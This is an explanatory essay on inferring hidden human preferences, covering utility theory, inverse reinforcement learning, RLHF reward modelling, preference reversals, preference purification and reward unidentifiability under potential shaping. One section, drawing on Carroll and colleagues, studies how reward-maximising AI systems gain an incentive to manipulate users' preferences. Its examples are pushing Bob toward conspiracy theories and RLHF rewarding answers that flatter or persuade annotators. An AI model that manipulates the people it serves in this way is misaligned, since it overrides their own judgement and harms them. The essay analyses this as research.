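# Why hidden human preferences are hard to infer and to combine

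## Wants, choices and the models that connect them

Preference inference means working out what people want from what they do and say. Economists use it to predict how buyers would respond to an untried tax, cognitive scientists use it to explain how people read each other's goals, and AI developers use it to train systems for tasks whose aims are hard to write down. All of them are trying to infer a latent preference, which is a ranking or valuation of outcomes that they attribute to a person but cannot observe directly. To infer it from behaviour, they need a model of how preferences produce behaviour.

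Suppose an office worker, Anna, prefers soup to pie and pie to salad for lunch. She does not see the soup, which is around a corner, so she buys the pie. On the way out, a colleague with whom she has agreed to eat better asks what she likes best in the canteen, and she says the salad. What she wants, what she buys and what she says she likes are three different dishes. A researcher with the till records would rank pie first, and one who overheard the conversation would rank salad first. Both would have accurate data but miss her preference for soup, because the first assumes that Anna knew her options and the second that she answered frankly.

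### Orderings and utilities

*Rationality, Preferences and Utility Theory* sets out the economists' simplest model of choice, in which people with complete knowledge rank the alternatives and choose the highest-ranked one their constraints allow. Anna doesn't fit this model because she lacks complete knowledge. Economists use the ranking both to predict what people will choose and to judge whether a change leaves them better off, so a mistaken ranking can lead to a mistaken policy as well as a mistaken forecast.

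A preference ordering is an "at least as good as" relation that is complete and transitive. Complete means that it compares any two options. Transitive means that if soup is at least as good as pie, and pie is at least as good as salad, then soup is at least as good as salad. A utility function assigns numbers to options so that preferred options get higher numbers. For a finite set of options, such a function exists if and only if the relation is complete and transitive.

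Utility is ordinal when only the order of the numbers means anything. Anna's ordering fits the numbers 3, 2 and 1 for soup, pie and salad, and it fits 100, 2 and 1 equally well. Utility is cardinal when the differences between the numbers also mean something, and the usual way to give them meaning is to ask about gambles. Anna might be offered a choice between a certain pie and a coin toss between soup and salad. If her utilities are 10, 9 and 0, the toss is worth 5 on average and she takes the pie. If they are 10, 1 and 0, she takes the toss, although her ranking of the three dishes is the same. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Frank Ramsey in 1926, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, devised the formal tools for this. The result is an interval scale, like Celsius, on which the zero point and the size of the unit are conventions. Utility here only represents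 preferences, which are the basic notion, whereas earlier writers treated it as a quantity of pleasure.

### Decisions that unfold over time

Many choices matter mainly for what they make possible later. To model them, researchers describe an environment consisting of a set of states, the actions available in each, and the probabilities of moving from one state to another. For example, an environment might have two states, rested and tired, and two actions, working late and going to bed early. Working late leaves a person tired the next evening, and going to bed early leaves them rested. A policy specifies which action, or mix of actions, a person takes in each state.

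A reward function adds numbers to the states and actions. Let late work bring 3 to a rested person and 1 to a tired one, and let an early night bring 0. The model treats the person as pursuing the discounted sum of these rewards,

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where rₜ is the reward on evening t and the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much tomorrow counts beside today. When the environment involves chance, the person pursues the average of this sum. An environment together with a reward function and a discount factor makes up a Markov decision process, the standard framework of the field.

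With γ = 0.9, a rested person who works late every evening collects 3 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, or 12 in total. Someone who works late when rested and sleeps when tired collects about 15.8. This alternating policy is best whenever γ exceeds 0.5. Below that, tomorrow counts for so little that working late every evening is best.

Reinforcement learning searches for a policy that collects as much reward as possible under a given reward function, while inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) tries to infer the reward function from behaviour. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) defines the IRL problem as finding the reward function that best explains a policy, or a set of observed sequences of states and actions, in an environment that is known except for its reward function. The definition doesn't specify what "best explains" means, and IRL methods differ in how they define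 it.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell posed the problem in 1998. Arora and Doshi report that he wanted, in part, to build computational models of human and animal behaviour, whose rewards are hard to specify by hand. He also argued that a reward function transfers to new situations better than a policy does. If the office in the example installs a nap room, a copied rule about late and early nights doesn't cover naps, but the reward numbers still apply once someone has described what a nap does.

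Russell and Andrew Ng followed in 2000 with *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, which characterises all the reward functions that make a given policy optimal. There are many, a problem they call degeneracy. To choose among them, they use a heuristic that selects the reward function that separates the observed policy most sharply from the alternatives. This makes the problem a linear program, a type of optimisation that computers solve efficiently.

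Arora and Doshi describe an early application of IRL in which researchers inferred an expert helicopter pilot's preferences over 24 features of flight and used them to teach a remote-controlled helicopter advanced manoeuvres. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) describe the largest published application they know of. Researchers estimated travellers' route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent.

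### Older relatives in economics

Economists had been inferring preferences from choices long before. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed what became revealed preference theory. If a shopper takes A when B is affordable, the choice reveals that they prefer A to B, and a consistent shopper will take B only when they can't afford A. Samuelson hoped to free the theory of the consumer "from any vestigial traces of the utility concept", as Alan Isaac quotes him in his lecture notes. By 1947, Isaac adds, Samuelson accepted that revealed preference and utility theory could complement each other. According to AIhub's *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023), research on eliciting preferences still deals mostly with single decisions, whereas IRL covers sequences of them.

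A closer relative is the estimation of dynamic discrete choice models, which John Rust developed in 1987 by extending Daniel McFadden's work on one-off choices. Economists use these models to predict what people would do under conditions nobody has yet observed. Denmark, for example, has long taxed new cars heavily, and the tax has varied too little to show what a lower one would do. Gillingham and colleagues (2022), whose work Rawat and Rust describe, therefore estimated Danish car owners' preferences and simulated other tax rates. They found that a lower tax on new cars combined with a higher tax on petrol would leave most citizens better off, raise more revenue from cars and cut carbon dioxide emissions.

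Real people in the same situation do different things, and a model in which everyone always takes the best action cannot account for that. Rust's answer was to suppose that each option carries a private component of reward, which the person sees and the economist does not. If these private components follow a particular bell-like distribution, the Gumbel distribution, the chance that a person in state s takes action a is

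P(a | s) = exp(β·Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β·Q(s, a′))

Here Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a now and continuing from there, the sum runs over all available actions a′, and β sets how closely choice follows value. At β = 0 the person picks at random, and when β is large the person almost always picks the best action. AI researchers call a person who chooses by this rule Boltzmann-rational.

Under this rule, mistakes that lose more value are rarer. In the example with γ = 0.9, suppose Q is calculated as if the person will follow the best policy from tomorrow on. Working late when tired then loses about 0.4 in value, and going to bed early when rested loses about 1.6. With β = 1, the person works late on about 40 per cent of tired evenings and goes to bed early on about 17 per cent of rested evenings.

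The formula has more than one justification. IRL researchers often derive it by assuming that people benefit from varying their behaviour, with the variety measured by entropy. Kang (2026) proves in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* that this assumption and Rust's private components lead to the same choice probabilities when the two models use matching scales, so nobody can tell from a record of states and actions which is right. A third interpretation treats the randomness as error. Rawat and Rust find it in Ramachandran and Amir's 2007 Bayesian version of IRL, although the values there are calculated as if the person will make no later errors.

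The reason for a person's choices can determine whether intervening helps or harms them. Suppose someone works late on 40 per cent of the evenings when they are tired. If they do so because of a deadline the observer doesn't know about, they choose well each time, and an assistant that switched off the laptop would do harm. If these evenings are lapses, the same assistant would help.

### Learning from comparisons

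Developers of AI language models mostly rely on a different kind of evidence. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people judge outputs that a system has already produced. In the usual pipeline, described in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), developers take a model that has learned to predict text and train it further on answers written by people. They then show annotators two answers to the same prompt and ask which is better, because comparing two answers is often much easier than writing an ideal one. In an example that Liu and colleagues take from a public dataset, someone asks who the president of South Africa is. One model replies "Jacob Zuma", and another names Cyril Ramaphosa and adds that political positions change and are worth checking. The annotator preferred the second answer, but the label does not show whether accuracy,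 caution or length decided the choice.

To turn such labels into scores, developers usually assume a Bradley–Terry model. Each answer y to a prompt x has a hidden score r(x, y), and the chance that an annotator prefers answer 1 to answer 2 is

P(1 over 2) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂)))

Under the Boltzmann formula with two options and β = 1, an answer that scores 1 point higher than the other has a 73 per cent chance of being chosen. A gap of 2 points raises the chance to 88 per cent, and equal scores give each answer a 50 per cent chance. Adding ten points to every answer's score leaves the gaps and therefore the predictions unchanged, so an absolute level of quality cannot be inferred from the comparisons.

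Developers train a reward model, usually a language model modified to output a single number, so that its scores make the annotators' actual verdicts as probable as possible. They then train the original system to produce answers that score highly, with a penalty for drifting far from its earlier behaviour. They add the penalty because the reward model is only an approximation, and training for high scores may produce answers that it overrates. Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimisation, skip the separate reward model and train the system directly on the comparisons.

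### Four obstacles

Preference inference can fail in four ways, which discussions often confuse. First, the person may have no preference to infer. Anna may have no preference between soup and pie until someone asks her, and the wording of the question may then help produce her answer. Philosophers and psychologists dispute how common this is.

Even where a preference exists, the data may not determine it. A preference is identifiable if unlimited data of the given kind would determine it uniquely, and partially identifiable if such data would narrow it to a set of candidates. A person who works late every night might be impatient, with γ = 0.2 and the rewards given earlier. But a patient person with γ = 0.9 would do the same if working late when tired brought a reward of 2 instead of 1. Watching the same routine for another ten years would not show which explanation is right. Cao, Cohen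 and Szpruch credit Russell's 1998 paper with the observation that the reward function remains unidentifiable even when the observer has perfect information about optimal behaviour.

Sometimes the right kind of data would settle the question, but there is too little of it. If two answers have a true score gap of 1, there is about a one in ten chance that the better-scored answer will win no more than five of ten independent comparisons. With a hundred comparisons, the chance that it will win no more than half is negligible. The number of observations needed to reach a given accuracy is called the sample complexity of the problem. More observations solve this problem, but they would not settle the case of the person who works late every night.

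Finally, the data may determine an answer that no computer can find in reasonable time. Computer scientists call an algorithm efficient if the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the input. For many problems, such as filling in a large sudoku grid or drawing up a timetable without clashes, a computer can check a proposed solution efficiently but may not be able to find one efficiently. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions can be checked efficiently. Nobody knows an efficient general algorithm for any NP-hard problem, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

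A problem can be computationally easy even when it has a vast number of candidate answers. Twenty options have about 2.4 billion billion possible rankings, yet an ordinary sorting method finds a person's ranking with fewer than a hundred questions if they answer consistently. Ng and Russell's linear program also efficiently chooses a reward function from an infinite set, but identifying the true one is difficult.

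NP-hardness is a worst-case notion. If the common belief is right, no algorithm for an NP-hard problem is both exact and fast on every input, but some methods may still do well on typical inputs or find approximate answers. Other worst-case results do not depend on any unproved belief. Many IRL methods have to repeatedly solve the forward problem, which is to find the best policy for a candidate reward function. Rawat and Rust cite a 1989 theorem by Chow and Tsitsiklis on how much work that takes when states and actions vary continuously. With five state variables and one choice variable, halving the permitted error multiplies the theorem's lower bound on the number of steps by about 2,000, whatever the algorithm. The bound does not apply to some problems with special structure.

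## Whether a person has a settled preference to be found

Anyone who tries to infer a person's preferences assumes that the person has them. Economists, psychologists and philosophers disagree about whether this is true, partly because they mean different things by "preference".

Some economists use "preference" to mean only a summary of a person's choices. Samuelson began this tradition in 1938, and Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer defended it seventy years later in *The Case for Mindless Economics*. They argue that economic models make claims only about choices, so evidence about what goes on in people's heads cannot refute the models. An economist of this school would say that the till records represent Anna correctly, because she took the pie from the dishes she knew about and there is no further fact about her ranking for the records to leave out.

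The philosopher Daniel Hausman objects that choice depends on belief as well as preference, as it did when Anna overlooked the soup. He regards preferences as mental states, specifically comparative evaluations that take into account everything the person considers relevant. Franz Dietrich and Christian List also treat preferences as mental states. In their model, people rank options by whichever of the options' properties motivate them at the time. If a colleague's remark makes health matter to Anna, her ranking can change even though the dishes are the same.

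The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic hold that people often construct a preference when asked for it, from the considerations the question brings to mind. Such a preference may still be a real mental state, but it did not exist before the question, and a different question might have produced a different one.

Other writers care less about what people want now than about what they would want under better conditions. The economist John Harsanyi defined a person's true preferences as those they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned as carefully as possible and were in a state of mind suited to rational choice. The philosopher Peter Railton asks what a fully informed and clear-thinking version of the person would want the actual person to want. He deliberately words it this way because the two versions may have different needs. For example, a fully informed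 Anna would not need a menu, but she would still want the actual Anna to read one.

### Preference reversals

The best-known evidence that people construct preferences comes from an experiment Lichtenstein and Slovic published in 1971. They paired bets with similar average payoffs. In each pair, the safer bet offered a high chance of a modest win, and the long shot offered a low chance of a large win. Participants first chose one bet from each pair. Later they saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price at which they would sell each. Of 173 participants, 127 put a higher price on the long shot in every pair in which they had chosen the safer bet.

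The economists David Grether and Charles Plott suspected that the result would disappear under proper economic conditions, and in 1979 they tested this. In one of their pairs of bets, the safer bet gave a 35 in 36 chance of winning $4 and otherwise lost $1. The long shot gave an 11 in 36 chance of winning $16 and otherwise lost $1.50. The two bets were worth almost the same on average, $3.86 and $3.85. One group of participants received a flat fee. The other group's answers affected their earnings, and the experimenters bought bets from them at randomly drawn prices, a method meant to make it best to state an honest asking price. When participants in the flat-fee group chose the safer bet, they put a higher price on the long shot 56 per cent of the time. In the group with money at stake, the figure was 70 per cent. When participants chose the long shot, they put a higher price on the safer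 bet only 11 per cent of the time in the flat-fee group and 13 per cent in the other.

Suppose someone chooses a safer bet over a long shot, but prices the safer bet at $4 and the long shot at $5. If the choice and the prices reveal one ranking, the person prefers the safer bet to the long shot, values the long shot at $5, prefers $5 to $4, and values the safer bet at $4. No utility function can represent this cycle, so at least one of the two, the choice or the pricing, is not a direct report of a stable ordering. Careless mistakes alone would not obviously make this reversal more common than the opposite one.

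The experiments do not show that the participants had no preference. They may have had a stable preference for the safer bet but a poor method of setting prices, perhaps because a question about dollars draws attention to the largest dollar amount. Edi Karni and Zvi Safra pointed out in 1987 that the random-price procedure guarantees honest prices only for people who obey expected utility theory, so someone with a stable ranking that violates the theory could also produce reversals. In 1990 Amos Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman used a design that avoids this problem and traced most reversals to overpricing of the long shots. The inconsistency therefore came mostly from how people were asked, but this doesn't establish that choices reveal the true ranking and prices distort it. Since the bets in each pair were worth almost the same, the results also reveal little about choices in which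 one option is far better than the other.

### Mistakes and the inner rational agent

Many behavioural economists respond to findings like these by treating some choices as mistakes. They reconstruct the preferences a person would have acted on if nothing had distorted their reasoning, and measure the person's welfare by those preferences. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, call this approach "preference purification", a term they take from Hausman.

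It is hard to say which choices are distorted. In an experiment that Infante and colleagues describe, students who chose between a coffee mug and various sums of money valued the mug at a median of $3.12. Students who were given the mug and could then sell it back valued it at $7.12. Both groups could leave with the same things. It is hard to see why owning a mug for a few minutes should double its value, but that does not show that $7.12 is too high or that $3.12 is too low. In another study, workers chose snacks for delivery a week later. They picked unhealthy ones more often if they chose in the late afternoon, when most were probably hungrier, even when the delivery time was the same.

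The axioms of expected utility theory give no more help. Many people prefer a certain $500,000 to a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of $2.5 million, an 89 per cent chance of $500,000 and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. Many of the same people prefer a 10 per cent chance of $2.5 million to an 11 per cent chance of $500,000. Writing u for utility, the first preference implies that

0.11·u($500,000) > 0.10·u($2,500,000) + 0.01·u($0)

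and the second implies the reverse. The axioms rule out the combination, but they don't identify which of the two preferences to correct.

Infante and colleagues develop their argument using an example that Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler made famous. Customers in a cafeteria tend to take whatever is displayed most prominently, and the director has to put something at the front. Sunstein and Thaler conclude that she should arrange the food to make the customers best off. She cannot give them what they would choose anyway, because that depends on the arrangement. Sunstein and Thaler write that in such a case the customers' true preferences "do not formally exist". Yet in their later book *Nudge* they describe their aim as making people better off as judged by themselves, which requires the customers to have some judgement of their own that the director can respect.

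The argument against purification can be set out in five steps.

1. Welfare economists judge policies by how well they satisfy people's preferences, and for this they need preferences that do not vary with irrelevant features of the context.
2. People's choices do vary with such features, including the position of a dish on a counter.
3. Purifiers treat this variation as error. They identify the true preference with what the person would choose given full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control.
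4. This yields an answer only if a person with those advantages would have a single ranking that holds across contexts. Purifiers therefore picture a rational agent inside each human being, enclosed in a psychological shell that interferes with its aims.
5. They offer no psychology of this inner agent and simply take its rationality as given.

Infante and colleagues conclude that it is a mistake to blame context-dependent choices on errors of reasoning. Their argument depends mostly on its fourth step. Suppose a customer has noticed both the fruit and the cake, knows what is in them and simply feels more like eating whichever is nearer. Better reasoning wouldn't obviously change that, or tell the customer which of the two desires to act on. Full attention would help only if the customer had overlooked the fruit, and complete information only if the customer didn't know what was in the cake.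 Infante and colleagues accept that a customer does make a mistake by choosing a more expensive energy tariff when suppliers sell an identical product under complicated tariffs, because prices rank those options objectively, whereas no such ranking exists for apples and chocolate bars.

In *On the Econ within* (2016), a reply to Hausman's comments on their article, Infante and colleagues acknowledge that he does not fully endorse the approach they attack. *The Econ within or the Econ above* defends purification more directly. It distinguishes procedural rationality, which concerns how people reason, from structural rationality, which concerns whether their attitudes fit together. A purified preference could then be part of a coherent set of attitudes without the doubtful assumption that an inner agent reasoned its way to it. But a customer's attitudes might be made coherent in more than one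 way, with either cake or fruit ranked first.

*Preference purification in behavioural welfare economics* traces the disagreement to a choice between two axioms. Consumer sovereignty ties a person's welfare to what they choose, while normative context-independence requires the standard of welfare to stay the same across contexts. When a person's choices vary with context, an economist cannot keep both axioms without qualifying at least one.

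In *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2008), B. Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel define welfare by people's choices rather than by hidden preferences. They separate the available options from ancillary conditions, which are features of the situation that may affect behaviour but that a planner should ignore, such as a default or the time at which someone chooses. An option x is unambiguously chosen over y if the person never chooses y when x is available, under any ancillary condition. For example, someone might choose a mug over sums of money only up to $3, but refuse to sell it for less than $7 once they own it. Whether or not they own the mug, they choose it over $2 and choose $8 over it. But they would choose $5 over the mug if they didn't own it, and the mug over $5 if they did, so Bernheim and Rangel leave that pair unranked.

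This relation can never run in a circle. If the person unambiguously chose x over y, y over z and z over x, they could choose nothing from a menu of all three, because each option would be ruled out by another. Bernheim and Rangel also prove that any criterion that ranks more pairs must sometimes contradict the person's choices. But the relation gives no ranking where guidance would be most useful, so the cafeteria director learns nothing about cake and fruit. Bernheim and Rangel concede that if economists counted every conceivable choice situation, inconsistencies might make choice "essentially useless as a normative guide". They therefore allow analysts to exclude some choices, such as those made in confusion, but deciding which to exclude reopens part of the dispute about mistakes.

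Economists still build models with a rational agent inside. In *Decision Making under Dual-System Thinking* (Masatlioglu and Vu, 2025), a deliberate system takes control with probability α and picks the best option, and otherwise an automatic system picks each option x with a probability proportional to its attractiveness w(x). The chance of choosing x from a menu S is

P(x from S) = (1 − α)·w(x)/Σ w(y) + α·[1 if x is best in S, otherwise 0]

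where the sum runs over every option y in S. Let α be 0.3, let the apple be best, and let the chocolate bar be three times as attractive. The person then takes the chocolate bar 52.5 per cent of the time, although their deliberate ranking puts the apple first. Masatlioglu and Vu prove that choices from menus of two and three options fix α, the ranking and the relative attractiveness uniquely. That is a strong result, but it presupposes the model. They also note that the same formula describes someone who follows a recommended ranking with probability α. In that case the data would identify a ranking that belongs to whoever made the recommendation.

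This difficulty is greater for idealised preferences of the kind Harsanyi and Railton describe, because they correct for ignorance as well as error. In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* (2015), the AI researcher Paul Christiano considers a simplified version of the problem. Given unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, the task is to find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. He considers even this problem wide open, because predicting behaviour perfectly doesn't show which parts of it are mistakes. He writes that progress in cognitive science might solve it, but is more likely to show that the question was not well defined.

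### Preferences that change

A person with a clear and well-informed preference today may have a different one next year. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget that and order fast food. The assistant could know exactly what Alice wanted on each occasion and still not know which wish to follow.

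Carroll and colleagues study such cases by extending the Markov decision process so that a person has a reward function for each cognitive state, and the AI system's actions can move the person from one state to another. In one example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob initially assigns a reward of 10 to each day without conspiracy theories and −100 to each day with them. One day of exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who assigns −100 to each day without them and 100 to each day with them. The total reward over three days therefore depends on whether it is calculated with Bob's initial reward function or his changed one.

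| Which Bob judges the three days | Never show conspiracy theories | Show them every day |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he was at the start | 30 | −300 |
| Bob as he is on each day | 30 | 100 |
| Bob as he is at the end | 30 | 300 |

A system that maximises Bob's satisfaction on each day will convert him, and so will one that maximises his verdict at the end. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained on clicks resemble the first, and that RLHF for language models resembles the second, because annotators judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have flattered or persuaded them. They prove for a class of simple cases that if the changed person can be given more reward on average than the unchanged one, a system that maximises day-by-day reward over a long enough period always has an incentive to change the person. Shortening the period does not reliably help, since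 clickbait gets clicks immediately and does its damage later.

Giving authority to the earlier self can entrench a bad starting point, even though it looks safer. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the developers learn his reward function, the system will keep him one, even if he later begins to have doubts. The system may also still change the person. In a case adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though being one would not make him happy. A system that served his initial ambition would push him into poetry, and he would then hate the life he had once wanted.

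Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find that each either permits undesirable influence or is extremely cautious. The most cautious one allows a policy only if it scores at least as well as doing nothing under every reward function the person might come to have. Doing nothing is the only policy that qualifies in Bob's case. This objective protects the earlier Bob's wishes, but it would also stop a tutor or a therapist from making changes that a person does not want now but would later welcome.

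Carroll and colleagues show why a better formula may not help by changing the story and keeping the numbers. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her to exercise. After it nudges her, she is full of energy and wants it to do so whenever she is tired. Many people would want the system to respect Bob's earlier preference and Diana's later one, but no rule that uses only the states, actions and rewards can do both, because the two cases are identical in those terms. The model leaves out facts that may matter, such as whether the change came about through deception or through experience. Carroll and colleagues grant that it is incomplete, but they doubt that developers could elicit everything relevant, and someone would still have to decide which changes are legitimate. Their examples are deliberately simple and use no human data, so they show that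 each objective can fail but not how often it would.

### Preferences as a target for AI systems

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that preferences are the wrong target for AI systems. They reject four assumptions they find throughout the field: that people roughly maximise a utility function, that rational agents should maximise expected utility, that an AI system serving one person should satisfy that person's preferences, and that one serving many people should satisfy their combined preferences.

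Zhi-Xuan and colleagues begin by noting that a preference ranks one option above another without giving the reasons. Without the reasons, it is hard to predict which judgment of an unfamiliar option a person would endorse. Sometimes a person's reasons don't produce a ranking at all. Someone choosing between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom may prefer neither, without finding the two equally good. If they did find them equally good, a small extra payment for moving would settle the choice, and it may well not. A utility function cannot represent this missing ranking, because it requires a complete ordering. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite experiments which indicate that people do have such gaps in their preferences, and propose modelling decisions in three stages. People first evaluate options by separate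 values such as freedom and security, then weigh those values against one another as far as they can, and then decide.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that for narrow tasks such as planning a trip, people can usually weigh cost against comfort, and a learned reward function may work well. For general-purpose assistants, they propose aiming instead at the normative ideal of a good assistant. It would remain uncertain about what the person values, help with hard choices without pretending to know the best answer, let the person's values develop without manipulating them, and refuse to harm others. They argue that RLHF already works somewhat like this. The annotator who compared two answers about the president of South Africa was judging which answer was better by standards such as truthfulness and helpfulness, not reporting a personal wish. Society would have to negotiate the standards for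 each kind of system.

Carroll and colleagues, whose paper shares an author with this critique, are less concerned about the mathematical form. They note that a reward function over the whole history can encode any desired behaviour, including compliance with norms. If so, the critique is stronger on where the numbers should come from. The proposal also still requires preference inference, since Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that a good assistant has to learn what each user prefers.

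*Constructive Alignment* (2026) takes the criticism further. It argues that people form preferences through their interactions with AI systems, and that these preferences range from passing wishes to long-term commitments, with no obvious reason to treat one level as authoritative. A developer who measures only whether a system satisfies expressed preferences cannot distinguish a system that respects people from one that has changed what they want. Defining a good assistant raises the same problem, because the assistant has to allow acceptable changes in a person's values and avoid manipulative ones. When Alice asks for fast food, a good assistant might remind her of her earlier instruction and ask whether she has changed her mind. If she says yes, the assistant still has to decide whether she meant that instruction for exactly this moment.

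## Reward ambiguity when the person is assumed to act rationally

Even if a person has a settled reward function and acts on it without error, an observer can't determine that function from the environment, the person's discount factor and their complete policy, including what they would do in states they seldom reach. No real study collects this much information.

One reason is that a constant reward function makes every policy optimal. If every action in every state brings a reward of 0, no action is a mistake, so any behaviour fits. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, add that no method can be guaranteed to recognise such indifference without misjudging other people. An indifferent person may behave exactly like someone who loves coffee, and a method that always detected the indifference would misjudge the coffee lover. Researchers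 usually assume that the reward is not constant and ask what ambiguity remains.

The scale and zero point of the rewards still cannot be inferred from behavior. Doubling every reward doubles the total that each policy collects, and with a discount factor of γ = 0.5, adding 5 to every reward adds 10 to each total. Neither change affects which policy is best. Amin and Singh regard these as changes of unit, as on any interval scale. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states describe the same incentives as 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1.

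### Potential shaping

Other changes to the reward function alter what the person seems to care about. Choose any function Φ that gives each state a number, called its potential, and replace the reward r with

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + γE[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s)

where s′ is the next state and E takes the average over the states to which the action may lead. This is potential shaping, and it never changes which policies are optimal in the environment for which r′ was calculated.

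To see why, follow a path through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. The first step adds γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) to the person's total. The second step adds γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁), but discounting multiplies this by γ. The additions therefore run

−Φ(s₀) + γΦ(s₁) − γΦ(s₁) + γ²Φ(s₂) − γ²Φ(s₂) + …

The gain on arriving in each state cancels against a loss on the next step, so after n steps only −Φ(s₀) and γⁿΦ(sₙ) remain. The second term shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the total discounted reward of every path from s₀ changes by the same amount, −Φ(s₀). When the environment involves chance, the same holds on average.

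In this example, a person is either at home (H) or at a café (C), and can stay or walk to the other place. γ is 0.5. Staying at the café gives a reward of 1, and every other action gives 0. Shaping with Φ(H) = 0 and Φ(C) = 4 gives the following rewards.

| | True reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Staying at home | 0 | 0 |
| Walking to the café | 0 | 0 + 0.5 × 4 − 0 = 2 |
| Staying at the café | 1 | 1 + 0.5 × 4 − 4 = −1 |
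| Leaving the café | 0 | 0 + 0.5 × 0 − 4 = −4 |

Under both reward functions, the best policy is to walk to the café and stay there. The shaped reward adds 2 for the walk and subtracts 2 on every later step. The discounted total of those later losses is 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2, which cancels the gain from the walk. But the original reward describes someone who likes sitting in the café, while the shaped reward describes someone who loves the walk, dislikes the café and stays only because leaving would be worse.

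Now let the two actions at home swap effects. Roadworks force anyone who sets out to return home, while a neighbour picks up anyone who stays at home and drives them to the café. Suppose an assistant has learned the shaped rewards and chooses the person's actions, starting from home. Setting out earns 2 on every step, for a total of 4. Staying at home earns 0, followed by −1 on every step at the café, for a total of −1. The assistant therefore makes the person set out on every step, for a true return of 0. Staying at home and then remaining at the café would have given a true return of 1.

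The mistake comes from attaching the 2 to the walk, when shaping added it because the walk led to the café. According to *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021), Andrew Ng and colleagues showed in 1999 that shaping preserves the optimal policies of every environment if the added reward depends on the state the person actually reaches. In the swapped environment, such a reward would add 2 for the lift and nothing for the walk. But an observer who has only seen walks from home end at the café cannot tell whether a reward is for walking or for arriving.

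### What imperfect choices add

A person who never errs shows only which action is best in each state, but a Boltzmann-rational person also shows how much better it is than the alternatives, because the probability of each action depends on its value. Suppose the person in the café example has β = 1 and accounts for the randomness of their own later choices. They walk to the café about 59 per cent of the time when they are at home, and stay about 79 per cent of the time when they are at the café. A constant reward would make both figures 50 per cent, so the observer can rule it out. Doubling the rewards would also change the percentages, so an observer who knows β can rule that out too. An observer who doesn't know β can't, because doubling the rewards and halving β gives the same behaviour.

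Shaping survives even here. It lowers the value of every action in a state by the same amount, Φ(s), and choice probabilities depend only on the differences between those values. Cao and colleagues prove that for any policy π that gives every action some chance, and for any function v of the state, exactly one reward function produces π as the person's policy and v as the values of the states:

r(s, a) = (1/β)·log π(a | s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)]

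Knowing the policy therefore narrows the reward to a set of candidates, with one free number for each state. The café example has four rewards, but the policy gives only two independent probabilities, so two numbers remain free, one for each state. One of these free numbers corresponds to adding a constant to every reward, and the other can change the person's apparent motives.

Setting v to 0 everywhere gives a simple candidate. With β = 1, each reward is then the logarithm of the action's probability. Staying at the café has a reward of about −0.23, walking there −0.53, staying at home −0.88 and leaving the café −1.58. Both places have the same value, so the future doesn't affect the choice. Cao and colleagues observe that many IRL methods implicitly treat people as short-sighted in this way.

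Econometricians reached the same conclusion earlier. As Kang recounts, Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar proved in 2002 that two reward functions produce the same choice probabilities in a dynamic discrete choice model only if they differ by a potential. The result holds for a given environment and discount factor, and more data of the same kind cannot resolve the remaining ambiguity.

### Observing several environments

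Amin and Singh classify the ambiguity by whether new environments could remove it. It is representational if the candidate rewards lead to the same behaviour in every environment, as rescaled rewards do, or if one of them is constant and so fits any behaviour. It is experimental if the candidates lead to the same behaviour only in the environments the observer has tried. Amin and Singh consider rewards that depend only on the state, but the café ambiguity is experimental in the same sense, because the true and shaped rewards lead to different behaviour once the roadworks begin.

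An observer can reduce this ambiguity by watching the person in several environments. Suppose a person ranks a café above a park and the park above home, and the observer sets the café's reward to 1 and home's to 0. The park's reward could be anything in between. The observer can then offer a choice between the park and a bus that goes to the café with probability p and otherwise returns home. The person must stay wherever they end up. Someone who chooses the park when p = 0.5 values it at 0.5 or more. Setting p to the midpoint of the remaining range halves that range with each choice, so ten choices locate the park's reward to within a thousandth. Von Neumann and Morgenstern used gambles in the same way for single decisions.

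Amin and Singh prove that an observer who can create any environment on a fixed set of states and actions can remove all the experimental ambiguity with only a logarithmic number of experiments. When only certain environments are available, repeatedly choosing the most informative one does nearly as well as possible. A psychologist who can rebuild a mouse's maze is in a good position to use these results, but they are hard to apply to studying how people choose careers.

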